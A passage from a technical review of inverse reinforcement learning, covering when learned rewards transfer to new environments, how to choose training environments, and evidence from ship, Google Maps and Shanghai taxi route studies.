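Their example has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the actions have no effect, and the next state is 0 with probability 3/4. In the second, the next state is 0 with probability 1/4, except that one action in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for any β above zero.

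Suppose that IRL returns the true reward with its sign reversed. This reward fits the demonstrations from the first environment perfectly, because no choice there makes any difference, and it almost fits those from the second. With β = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the expert picks the special action about 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% under the reversed one. Separating these rates by two standard errors would take about 50,000 observed choices.

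In a third environment, an agent in state 0 can either stay there or move to state 1 for good. The policy for the reversed reward mostly stays, and loses 4.81 out of a possible 16.2, counting the entropy bonus. (The transition rule printed in the paper puts the choice in state 1, which would give a loss of about 1.1, but the published 4.81 matches the version described here.)

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two environments are. Each environment's invisible changes form a linear subspace, like a plane through the origin, and the measure is the set of principal angles between the two subspaces. The smallest angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constants. If the second-smallest is also zero, the subspaces share another direction and the rank condition fails. If it is small but positive, the condition holds, but some non-constant change that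 is invisible in one environment is nearly invisible in the other.

Suppose both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the learned reward. The loss from using that reward in any other environment is then at most

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

where θ₂ is the second principal angle, and η and σ are constants that depend on the entropy bonus and the class of rewards. Halving a small angle makes the bound about four times larger. The constants are enormous. With five actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards no larger than the weight on the entropy bonus, two of the factors alone multiply to about 10¹⁷. The angle is useful for comparing pairs of environments, but the bound can't predict the actual loss.

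Fitting one reward to several experts needs only a small change to the usual loop. In each round, the algorithm finds the soft-optimal policy in every training environment, subtracts the expert's visits from the learner's in each, adds up the differences and updates the reward once. Averaging separately learned rewards would not give the same result, because each could contain a different change that the demonstrations in its environment don't reveal.

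Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested this on another windy grid, where the wind was part of the dynamics but not the state. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. When the wind was stronger, the second angle was larger, and rewards learned from the same number of demonstrations transferred better, both to a south wind and to a windless grid with the actions rearranged.

The paper also gives a guarantee for a single expert. The loss in a new environment is at most the larger of two terms. One shrinks as the reward fits the expert better. The other depends on the *largest* angle between the training environment and the new one, and more data does not reduce it. So one expert can be enough if the dynamics change only slightly. Deciding whether a moved wall counts as slight requires computing the angle itself, because the paper's general bound on its sine is too loose. A sine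 is never more than 1, but the bound is at least 40 for one moved wall in a 49-cell maze with γ = 0.9.

### From one source to one target

These guarantees cover many possible targets. In practice, there is often one known target with some data but no expert demonstrations. Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Like the econometricians, they remove the ambiguity with an assumption, and the reward transfers only if that assumption is correct. They then analyse how estimation errors in the source affect the policy in the target.

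Their bound on the squared error in the target's action values has one term for each data set, and each term is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of transitions in that set. The bound on regret is proportional to the square root of the sum of these terms, so halving the regret bound takes 16 times as much data from each environment.

The bound also requires coverage, meaning that the source data must include, at a reasonable frequency, the states and actions that the best target policy uses. This is a problem when a wall has moved, because the new route may run through cells that the expert had good reason to avoid. If a state-action pair makes up a fifth of the new policy's discounted transitions but only one in 1,000 of the source transitions, the ratio is 200, and part of the bound grows by that factor.

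Hao and colleagues compare two ways to do the transfer. The modular method learns a reward, freezes it and then plans in the target, as in the maze tests. Any remaining error in the source fit passes directly into the target's rewards. The coupled method solves the source and target equations together, which cancels the direct effect of that error, although errors in the estimated source dynamics remain.

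They tested both methods on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight actions, using 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes. With the target policy at the least random of three settings, the coupled method cut the mean squared error in the value of target states from 83.4 to 6.7. Regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, so the simpler method was nearly as good for choosing treatments.

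### Letting the learner choose the mazes

An experimenter who can move a maze's walls must choose which mazes to build. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter who can create any dynamics. They assume that the expert is perfectly optimal, the reward depends only on the state, and the experimenter sees the expert's whole policy.

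Their method pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay in its state or switch to the other one in the pair. Each choice shows which of the two is better, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. The same procedure finds the worst state. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying put and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best one otherwise. Repeatedly halving the range of possible α finds the value at which the agent is indifferent, which gives that state's reward on a scale from worst to best. Each experiment can test all the states at once, so fewer than 20 experiments are enough for 49 states and an accuracy of 0.01.

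Real mazes don't allow such jumps between distant cells. When the experimenter can only place walls, Amin and Singh keep track of all the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour so far. They then choose the maze that would rule out the most of these rewards if the expert's behaviour there were as uninformative as possible. They tested this on 10 × 10 grids with a reward of 10 in one cell, 1 in five cells and 0 in the rest.

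After 25 mazes, the largest error in any cell's reward was 0.27 with this rule and 0.97 with the better of two ways of picking mazes at random. The rule reached the same error with 16 mazes as random picking did with 25. With a single maze, the error stayed above 5, even for the best of 100 mazes. The error is this large because an agent heading for the large prize may pass through a small one on the way, and its route looks the same whether or not the small one is worth anything. Only a maze where the large prize is far away and the small one is close shows how the agent compares them.

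Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose mazes by the learner's expected regret instead. They draw rewards from a Bayesian posterior and, for each available maze, find the policy with the lowest average regret over those rewards. They then ask the expert to demonstrate in the maze where this lowest regret is highest.

If the posterior in the two-corridor example is split evenly between the true reward and the learned table, the regret in the training maze is zero, so another demonstration there would not help. In the changed maze, the best compromise is to go right, which has a regret of 0 under the true reward and 0.244 under the table, an average of 0.12. The rule therefore picks the changed maze, where the expert's first turn shows which reward is correct. If the highest regret across the available mazes reaches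 zero, planning with the average of the posterior rewards gives optimal behavior in all of them.

In a maze with three goals and several lava squares, the expert would only walk to the nearest goal if the layout were fixed. Demonstrations in three mazes chosen by this rule revealed all three goals and most of the lava. The rule rarely picks a maze that the expert can't solve, because regret is close to zero where nobody can do well. Kleine Buening and colleagues also adapted the rule to adversarial IRL, for use in environments too large for exact Bayesian calculation.

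### Choosing by information gain

Villin and colleagues replace regret with a measure of information, and prove that the resulting reward transfers. Like the Hessian test for a single environment, the measure uses curvature, or how strongly the expert's policy would respond to a change in the reward weights. Write H_P for the information that environment P provides, and H_k for the total from the first k rounds of demonstrations. The information gain of P is

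$$g_k(P)=\big\lVert \mathcal H_k^{-1/2}\,\mathcal H_P\,\mathcal H_k^{-1/2}\big\rVert$$

The gain from P is the largest ratio of the information in P to the information already collected, taken over all directions in weight space that some available environment can reveal. Suppose the learner has collected 50 units of information about one direction and 2 about another. A demonstration in maze A would add 5 and 0.1 units, so the ratios are 0.1 and 0.05. A demonstration in maze B would add 0.5 and 1, so the ratios are 0.01 and 0.5. Maze B would add less information in total, but its gain is 0.5 and maze A's is only 0.1, so the learner asks for the next demonstration in maze B.

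The expert's policy in B depends heavily on the direction that the learner knows little about, so the reward learned so far is likely to do worst in B. Villin and colleagues prove that the loss from transfer to each environment is at most that environment's gain multiplied by a factor that is the same for all environments, which is why their rule picks the environment with the largest gain.

The curvature depends on the true reward, so the learner has to calculate it from the current estimate, which is unreliable when there are few demonstrations. The method therefore begins with a warm-up, in which the expert demonstrates in each available environment in turn. The required length of the warm-up also depends on the true reward, so the experiments simply set it to a third of the budget. If going back to the expert after each round is impractical, one can choose all the environments in advance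 by calculating the curvature for a reward of zero.

After the warm-up, the loss in any environment P, including one outside the training set, has a bound with two parts:

$$\text{loss}(P)\;\lesssim\;\frac{d_\star\,d_U}{\text{number of trajectories}}\;+\;g_\perp(P)\,B^2$$

Here d_U is the number of reward directions that the training environments together reveal, d⋆ is a related measure of how noisy the demonstrations are, and B limits the size of the weights. The bound leaves out constants and logarithms. The first part shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. In the second part, g⊥(P) measures how much the best policy in P depends on directions that *none* of the training environments reveal. This part can be reduced only by adding a different environment, not by collecting more demonstrations in the same ones.

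Villin and colleagues tested the rule on sets of 100 of their 49-cell mazes, which differed only in their randomly placed walls. Without a warm-up, active choice reached the same worst-case loss with 20 trajectories as taking the mazes in rotation did with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 trajectories, so the warm-up that the theory requires slowed learning here.

The rule often chose mazes where walls cut off every goal. In such a maze, a soft-optimal expert wanders evenly among the open cells, which shows that those cells all have the same reward. In a solvable maze, the expert heads for a goal and reveals less about whether the open cells have equal rewards. The result depends heavily on the model of the expert. A person in an unsolvable maze might stand still or give up, and the method would infer a preference for wherever they stopped. Choosing mazes by regret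 seems safer for human demonstrators because it avoids unsolvable mazes.

Their tests on random decision problems, in which behavioural cloning beat single-environment IRL, also included methods that learned from ten environments. The environments in each training set were either all about equally different from one another or a mix of near-duplicates and isolated ones. The table gives the worst-case loss over the 1,000 unseen dynamics, multiplied by 100.

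| Method | Equally different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Choice by regret (Kleine Buening and colleagues) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| RIME, which imitates experts from several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
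| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

In the first column, nearly all the improvement comes from having several environments. Rotation cuts the loss from 18.18 with single-environment IRL to 3.15, and active choice lowers it by only another 0.29. In the second column, the choice of environment matters much more because rotation keeps returning to near-duplicate environments. Rotation does hardly better there than copying the policy from one environment, while active choice reduces the loss by more than a third.

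Single-environment IRL may have done worse than behavioural cloning because its demonstrations gave no information about some directions of the reward. Planning in a new environment can then follow errors in the learned reward, which a copied policy would not. With demonstrations from only one environment, inferring a reward is therefore not necessarily safer than copying the policy. When the training environments were all equivalent, so that any reward learned in one transferred to the others, all the methods did about equally well on those environments.

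The theory explains less of this than it seems to, because its advantage over rotation applies only when there are more environments than reward directions, and these random problems had more than ten directions but only ten environments. The tests also used small tables of states, rewards that are linear in known features, and simulated experts whose randomness the learner knew exactly. Villin and colleagues prove that a wrong assumption about the expert adds an error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is, but they leave larger environments and neural rewards for future work.

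### When only one environment is available

Often researchers can't change the environment, and their data come from one city or one building. More than one reward then fits the data, and most IRL methods return whichever one the optimiser reaches. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) call this a best-case approach, since it works only if that reward is close enough to the true one.

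Lazzati and Metelli instead propose averaging the rewards that fit the demonstrations. For a fixed policy, the expected return is linear in the reward, so the policy with the lowest average regret over a set of rewards is the best policy for the average reward, or centroid. The set of rewards that fit is unbounded and has no average unless it is limited. They limit the size of the values and advantages so that every policy the expert might have shown has equal weight in the original environment.

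For a soft-optimal expert, the centroid is then log π(a | s), the log-probability reward, because the terms containing v in the formula for the complete set average to zero when v is as likely to be positive as negative. For a perfectly optimal expert, the centroid is 1 for each demonstrated action and 0 for the alternatives in the same state.

So averaging all the rewards that fit the demonstrations again gives a reward that sends the agent into the new wall. Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency. They reversed the direction keys on a 10 × 10 grid, so that pressing left moved the agent right, and the agent following the centroid's policy mostly tried to repeat the expert's actions in the same cells. The simulations don't compare the result with a true reward. The centroid is easy to estimate from demonstrations alone, but without further assumptions about the reward, it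 offers little beyond imitation.

The cautious alternative is to prepare for the worst case. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, choose the policy whose largest possible regret in the new environment, over all rewards that fit, is smallest:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{r\ \text{fits}}\;\big[J^*_{\text{new}}(r)-J^\pi_{\text{new}}(r)\big]$$

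Here J*_new(r) is the best possible return in the new environment if r is the true reward, and J^π_new(r) is policy π's return there under the same reward. In the changed two-corridor maze, if the only candidate rewards were the true reward and the learned table, going left could lose 0.9 and going right at most 0.244. A policy that goes right 79% of the time would lower the worst-case loss to about 0.19.

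They call the value of this expression the uninformativeness of the data for the intended use. Unlike a rank test, it measures how large the loss could be. A low value means that the remaining ambiguity hardly matters for this maze, even if the reward is far from identified. If the value is too high, no policy is safe under every reward that fits the data, and the options are to collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee.

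This calculation is generally hard to do when planning in a new environment, and the policy it gives may be too cautious to be useful. The robustness paper's efficient algorithm only estimates how much better one given policy is than another. Restricting the reward to a few features first would rule out many of the worst cases, but the guarantee would then depend on those features being the right ones.

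## Learned rewards on real roads and shipping routes

Nobody knows the true reward of a ship's captain or a taxi driver, so studies of real behaviour can't report regret or a reward distance. Researchers have to judge a learned reward by how it performs on trips left out of training, and the result depends on which trips they leave out. Most of the evidence comes from three studies. *Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026) covers cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2024) fits rewards to the trips of Google Maps users. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (Zhao and Liang, 2022) uses taxi trips in Shanghai.

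| Test | Kept out of training | Common to training and test |
|---|---|---|
| Arctic ships, main test | 41 of 195 vessels | The map |
| Arctic ships, second test | The final months, mostly for vessels used in training | The map |
| Google Maps, main test | Trips on other dates in the same two weeks | The road network |
| Google Maps, second test | Whole regions | Only the features |
| Shanghai taxis | Destinations | The road network and the same six days |

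Only the second Google Maps test uses a new map.

### Three tests on Arctic ships

The Arctic data contain 3,186 voyages by 202 vessels between July and October, from 2016 to 2024. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues divided the water into 14,206 hexagonal cells, each about 7 km wide. At each step a ship stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring cell, and moves always succeed. Of the twenty features that describe the state, five cover ice, temperature, wind and waves, six cover the ship's position and the distance and direction to its goal, and nine describe the ship.

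The learned reward is defined in terms of distance and direction to the goal, so it also applies to voyages with other goals. The paper splits the data by vessel, so some test ships may have sailed to ports that also appear in training, even though the paper calls the test goals held out.

The main comparison covers three rewards. The first is linear and learned with maximum causal entropy IRL. The second is learned with a simplified AIRL, which trains an ordinary classifier and uses its output directly as the reward, with no separate shaping term. The third adds eight hidden numbers per vessel, inferred from three of the vessel's other voyages, and is a form of meta-IRL, which adapts a shared reward to each demonstrator. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also tested standard AIRL with a state-only reward, the meta-IRL method's original code, and several imitation methods.

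They judged the methods in three ways. The first was held-out log-likelihood. The second was the distance between complete routes and the real ones, measured as the farthest that either route strays from the other. The third was how often a new policy, trained on each frozen reward, reached the goal within 512 steps.

| Method | Log-likelihood per move | Goals reached by a new policy |
|---|---|---|
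| Random moves | −1.90 | 0.089 |
| Linear reward | −1.76 | 0.175 |
| Simplified AIRL | −1.49 | 0.591 |
| Simplified AIRL with hidden vessel traits | −1.62 | 0.592 |
| Standard AIRL, state-only reward | −1.43 | 0.809 |
| Original meta-IRL code | −1.29 | 0.350 |
| GAIL | −1.38 | 0.617 |
| Behavioural cloning | −1.26 | No reward to test |
| Sequence model with memory of the voyage | −0.82 | No reward to test |

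The paper's headline result is that the simplified AIRL improves held-out likelihood by 50.9% over the linear reward. That figure weights every vessel equally, including a few on which the linear reward did extremely badly. When every move is weighted equally, the improvement is 30.3%, with the typical probability assigned to the ship's actual move rising from 17% to 22%. The sequence model assigns that move a typical probability of 44%.

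Among the learned rewards, the one from the original meta-IRL code has the best likelihood, but the linear reward gives the most realistic routes. Its routes stray 45.6 km from the real ones, or about seven cells, compared with 176.6 km for the original code. Routes from the simplified AIRL, with or without hidden traits, are 12 to 14 times too long. The average test voyage has about 85 moves, so a slight tendency to turn back can add up to a very long detour. In the six published examples, the linear reward's routes follow the right corridor but never reach the destination.

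Retraining gives a third ranking, with standard AIRL first and the linear reward last. The linear reward had converged by the usual checks, since three random seeds gave almost identical weights. A new policy trained on it reached 38.5% of goals at its peak but only 17.5% after further training, because the agent learned to loiter in cells with high reward. Arriving ends the voyage and stops the reward, so an agent can earn more by staying in a cell where the reward is positive. The behaviour got worse as the policy optimised the reward better, so the fault lay in the reward rather than the policy search.

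The original code averaged 0.350 across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.240. One seed scored 0.093, about the same as random moves, so the other two averaged about 0.48. Its rewards had grown to around 1,000 in size. Adding a learned shaping term raised the average to 0.43. Since shaping should leave the best policy unchanged, part of the problem was probably that the raw reward was hard to optimise. The likelihood is good, and close to that of behavioural cloning, because the code's training objective includes a term for imitating the expert's actions directly.

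### What reaching the goal shows

GAIL's score is surprising because GAIL isn't supposed to recover a reward. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues froze −log(1 − D), where D is the classifier's probability that a move came from the expert, and trained a new policy on it. That policy reached 61.7% of goals, slightly more than with the simplified AIRL. The two rewards are closely related, since the simplified AIRL uses log D − log(1 − D), which also rises with D.

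If training had reached its optimum, D would be one half everywhere, so each score would be the same for every move and useless as a reward. The frozen scores probably worked because the learner was still far from matching the expert. The policy trained alongside the reward with hidden traits reached only 4.2% of goals, so a classifier could still tell its ships from the expert's by whether they were heading for their destinations.

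This also shows that a reward could achieve a good goal-reaching score just by encouraging the ship to get closer to its destination, without containing anything about ice. The study compares the rewards with random moves, which is a weak baseline. As in the maze tests, a better control would be a policy trained on a constant penalty per step. The state includes the distance and direction to the goal, so such a policy might learn to arrive without using the demonstrations. Without that comparison, the 0.809 for standard AIRL shows that its reward is fairly safe to optimise, but we can't tell how much of what captains care about is in it.

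### Do different ships want different things?

Vessel identity accounts for about a third of the variation in voyage features such as speed and straightness. But adding hidden traits to the model lowered the likelihood by 16.5% when every vessel was weighted equally. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues attribute the drop to ships following similar paths at different speeds, because speed isn't an action in their model. Much of the remaining variation comes from the ships' routes. When the researchers subtracted each route's average, the ratio of between-vessel to within-vessel variation fell from 1.03 to 0.23.

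One check in the Arctic shipping study weakens its conclusion that ships need no individual rewards. The check simulated two groups of ships with different directional habits, and the hidden traits did not separate the groups. The method could therefore also miss differences between real ships in the Arctic. However, the check used only one seed and ten test vessels.

They also claim to prove that the nine ship features cannot affect the linear model's predictions, because these features stay constant during a voyage. But they overlook that a voyage ends when the ship arrives, so even a constant reward per step can affect how directly the ship heads for its goal. The results are consistent with this, since removing the features lowered the linear model's log-likelihood from −1.76 to −1.90, no better than random moves.

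In the same study, the simplified AIRL again had the best likelihood of the three main rewards in the Gulf of St. Lawrence. The researchers fitted new models for the Gulf, so this comparison doesn't test whether a reward learned in the Arctic transfers there.

### Fitting a reward to the world's roads

In the Google Maps study, each state is a road segment. There are about 200 million of them, and 110 million training trips. Ordinary maximum entropy IRL is slow at this scale because it has to plan for each trip's destination in every round. Barnes and colleagues developed a cheaper method, receding horizon inverse planning, which considers many possible routes for the next few turns and only the best route after that:

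1. Use a shortest-path search to find the best route to the destination from every segment under the current reward.
2. Starting from those values, apply the soft-optimal formulas for Q and V a fixed number of times, H.
3. From each segment on the driver's route, follow the resulting policy for H steps and then the best route to the destination. Repeat this with the driver's actual next turn as the first step.
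4. Raise the reward of segments that appear more often when the driver's turn comes first, and lower the reward of those that appear less often.

The method reduces to maximum margin planning when H = 0 and to maximum entropy IRL when H is unlimited. In a comparison on a smaller problem, H = 10 gave the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy IRL.

A limited horizon also avoids a convergence problem. These trips have no discounting, so the soft value of a segment depends on the sum of the weights of all routes to the destination, including routes with loops. Suppose every segment leads to two others and has a reward of −c. There are then about 2ⁿ routes of n segments, each with weight e^(−cn), so the sum is finite only if c is greater than ln 2, or about 0.69. Barnes and colleagues prove a general version of this condition. In practice, they saw the loss of maximum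 entropy IRL jump when rewards came close to zero.

They also require every reward to be zero or negative, with zero at the destination. Loitering therefore can't increase the total reward, which prevents the failure seen with the linear reward in the Arctic.

A learned reward suits this problem because each request may have a different destination. If a driver dislikes unpaved roads wherever the trip ends, a new destination changes only the final segment, and the other rewards stay the same. A reward table has one number for each turn from each segment, but a policy table would need a separate set of those numbers for each of the 200 million possible destinations. Google can compute the rewards once, store them, and answer each request with a fast route search.

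### What the 16 to 24% gain measures

Barnes and colleagues report that learned rewards improved route accuracy over their baseline by a relative 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for two-wheelers such as scooters. The baseline uses predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. A predicted route counts as correct only if it exactly matches the driven route. For driving, the share of exact matches worldwide rose from 42.8% to 49.6%, while average route overlap rose less, from 69.1% to 72.1%. For two-wheelers, exact matches rose from 44.8% to 55.6%. The abstract describes both accuracy gains as global, but the two-wheeler result comes from nine metropolitan areas.

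The form of the reward mattered much more than the IRL algorithm. These are the driving results of the new method in the same nine areas:

| Reward | Exact matches | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time with hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | Not reported |
| Linear in road features | 45.5% | 3.93 |
| Neural network on road features | 46.3% | 3.59 |
| One number per road segment | 49.3% | 26.75 |
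| Neural network plus one number per segment | 50.3% | 2.88 |

With the last of these rewards, ordinary maximum entropy IRL matched 50.1% of routes, almost as many as the new method.

More than half of the improvement over the hand-tuned penalties came from adding a separate number for each road segment, and these numbers contain no information about roads elsewhere. Some of them correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes, and training gave that segment a large positive correction. This improves today's routes, but the reward would be wrong if someone started closing the gate.

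Likelihood and accuracy rank the two models differently here too. The model that uses only one number per segment gets more exact matches than the neural network, but its likelihood is far worse. It may assign almost no probability to many of the routes it fails to predict.

Another weakness is that the demonstrations come from trips on which the driver had navigation switched on. Many drivers were probably following a route Google had suggested, so the learned reward may partly reproduce Google's earlier routing. Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) make a similar objection in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of models of route and activity choice. They note that the platform selects the observed routes, so those routes may not reveal what the wider population prefers.

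### New destinations in Shanghai

Zhao and Liang used 24,470 taxi trips from April 2015 on a network of 712 road links. Standard AIRL often produced routes that looped, so they added features such as the shortest distance to the destination and the number of turns on the shortest route. These destination features reduced the error from 0.83 to 0.23, measured as the number of edits needed to turn a predicted route into a real one, divided by the route's length.

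To test transfer, they removed some destinations from the training data and predicted trips to them. Their version of AIRL did best whether trained on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 trips. Behavioural cloning was much worse with the two smaller sets, but about as good with 10,000.

This is a mild test of new destinations. The trips end on 664 of the 712 links, and the average link is 200 metres long, so most of the excluded destinations were probably close to a training destination.

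This test also evaluates the policy rather than the reward, because the predicted routes come from the policy trained alongside the reward, and Zhao and Liang never train a new policy on the frozen reward. The destination features help any policy head towards a new destination, which may be why behavioural cloning could catch up without learning a reward. AIRL's advantage with few trips is real and useful, but it doesn't show that the reward transfers.

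The same applies to their example of a closed road. They removed one link, recalculated the features and applied the trained models, and AIRL's predicted detours looked sensible. But the recalculated distances already reflect the closure, so a policy that moves towards the destination can find a way round. The closure was hypothetical, so there were no real detours to compare with the predictions.

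In a separate experiment with the 50 busiest drivers, Zhao and Liang let the model learn hidden traits for each driver. This raised the probability the model assigned to a typical test route by about 40%. The Arctic study found no such benefit, even in its second test, where most of the ships had also appeared in training. This may be because its model inferred each ship's traits from only three voyages, while the Shanghai model could learn from 80% of each driver's trips.

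### Transfer to another city

Tran and colleagues searched the literature up to August 2026 and found little evidence about transfer between road networks, or about how travellers respond to real changes such as tolls and closures. They say the Shanghai study's success with new destinations doesn't prove that the reward stays the same across cities or policies. Zhao and Liang leave new networks and cities to future research.

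The one direct test is in the Google Maps paper, where Barnes and colleagues took the reward learned in each of five regions and used it in the other four. The table shows the change in accuracy, in per cent, compared with the reward learned locally.

| Trained in | Barcelona | Enschede | Nottingham | Strasbourg | Syracuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 0.0 | −6.0 | −2.8 | −3.7 | −9.1 |
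| Enschede | −1.5 | 0.0 | −1.7 | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Nottingham | 0.4 | −2.8 | 0.0 | −1.0 | −4.4 |
| Strasbourg | 0.4 | −3.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −2.5 |
| Syracuse | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1.2 | −2.7 | 0.0 |

The 20 transfers lost 2.5 on average. Two did slightly better than the local reward, and the worst lost 9.1. A single successful transfer is also weak evidence that the reverse transfer will work. The reward from Syracuse works almost perfectly in Barcelona, but the reward from Barcelona does worst of all in Syracuse.

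If the figures are percentage points, a loss of 2.5 would cancel most of the 3.5 points that the neural network gained over the hand-tuned penalties in the nine metropolitan areas. The table doesn't include the hand-tuned penalties, so it doesn't show whether an imported reward is still better than they are.

Barnes and colleagues attribute the losses to local preferences and train a separate reward for each region. But both the drivers and the roads differ between regions, so the losses could have other causes. The Barcelona data may contain few examples of the kinds of road that are common around Syracuse, which would leave the rewards for those roads poorly determined. A feature such as road type may also mean something different in another country. Separating these explanations would require data from drivers who have made trips in both places.

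Some methods assume that preferences carry over. *GTG* (2025) generates realistic trips for cities without trip data. It learns how travellers weigh observable road costs, adds a hidden cost estimated by a neural network, and runs a shortest-path search in the new city. The paper explicitly assumes that this way of combining costs is consistent across cities. The losses between Google's five regions suggest that this is at best approximately true.

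Tran and colleagues recommend keeping entire networks out of training. To test responses to a toll or closure, they recommend fitting the model to data from before the change, then predicting behaviour after it without refitting. For a learned reward, the route search should use only the frozen reward and the new map. The frozen reward's predictions should be compared with those of a reward learned locally, the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties, and a copied policy that uses the same features.
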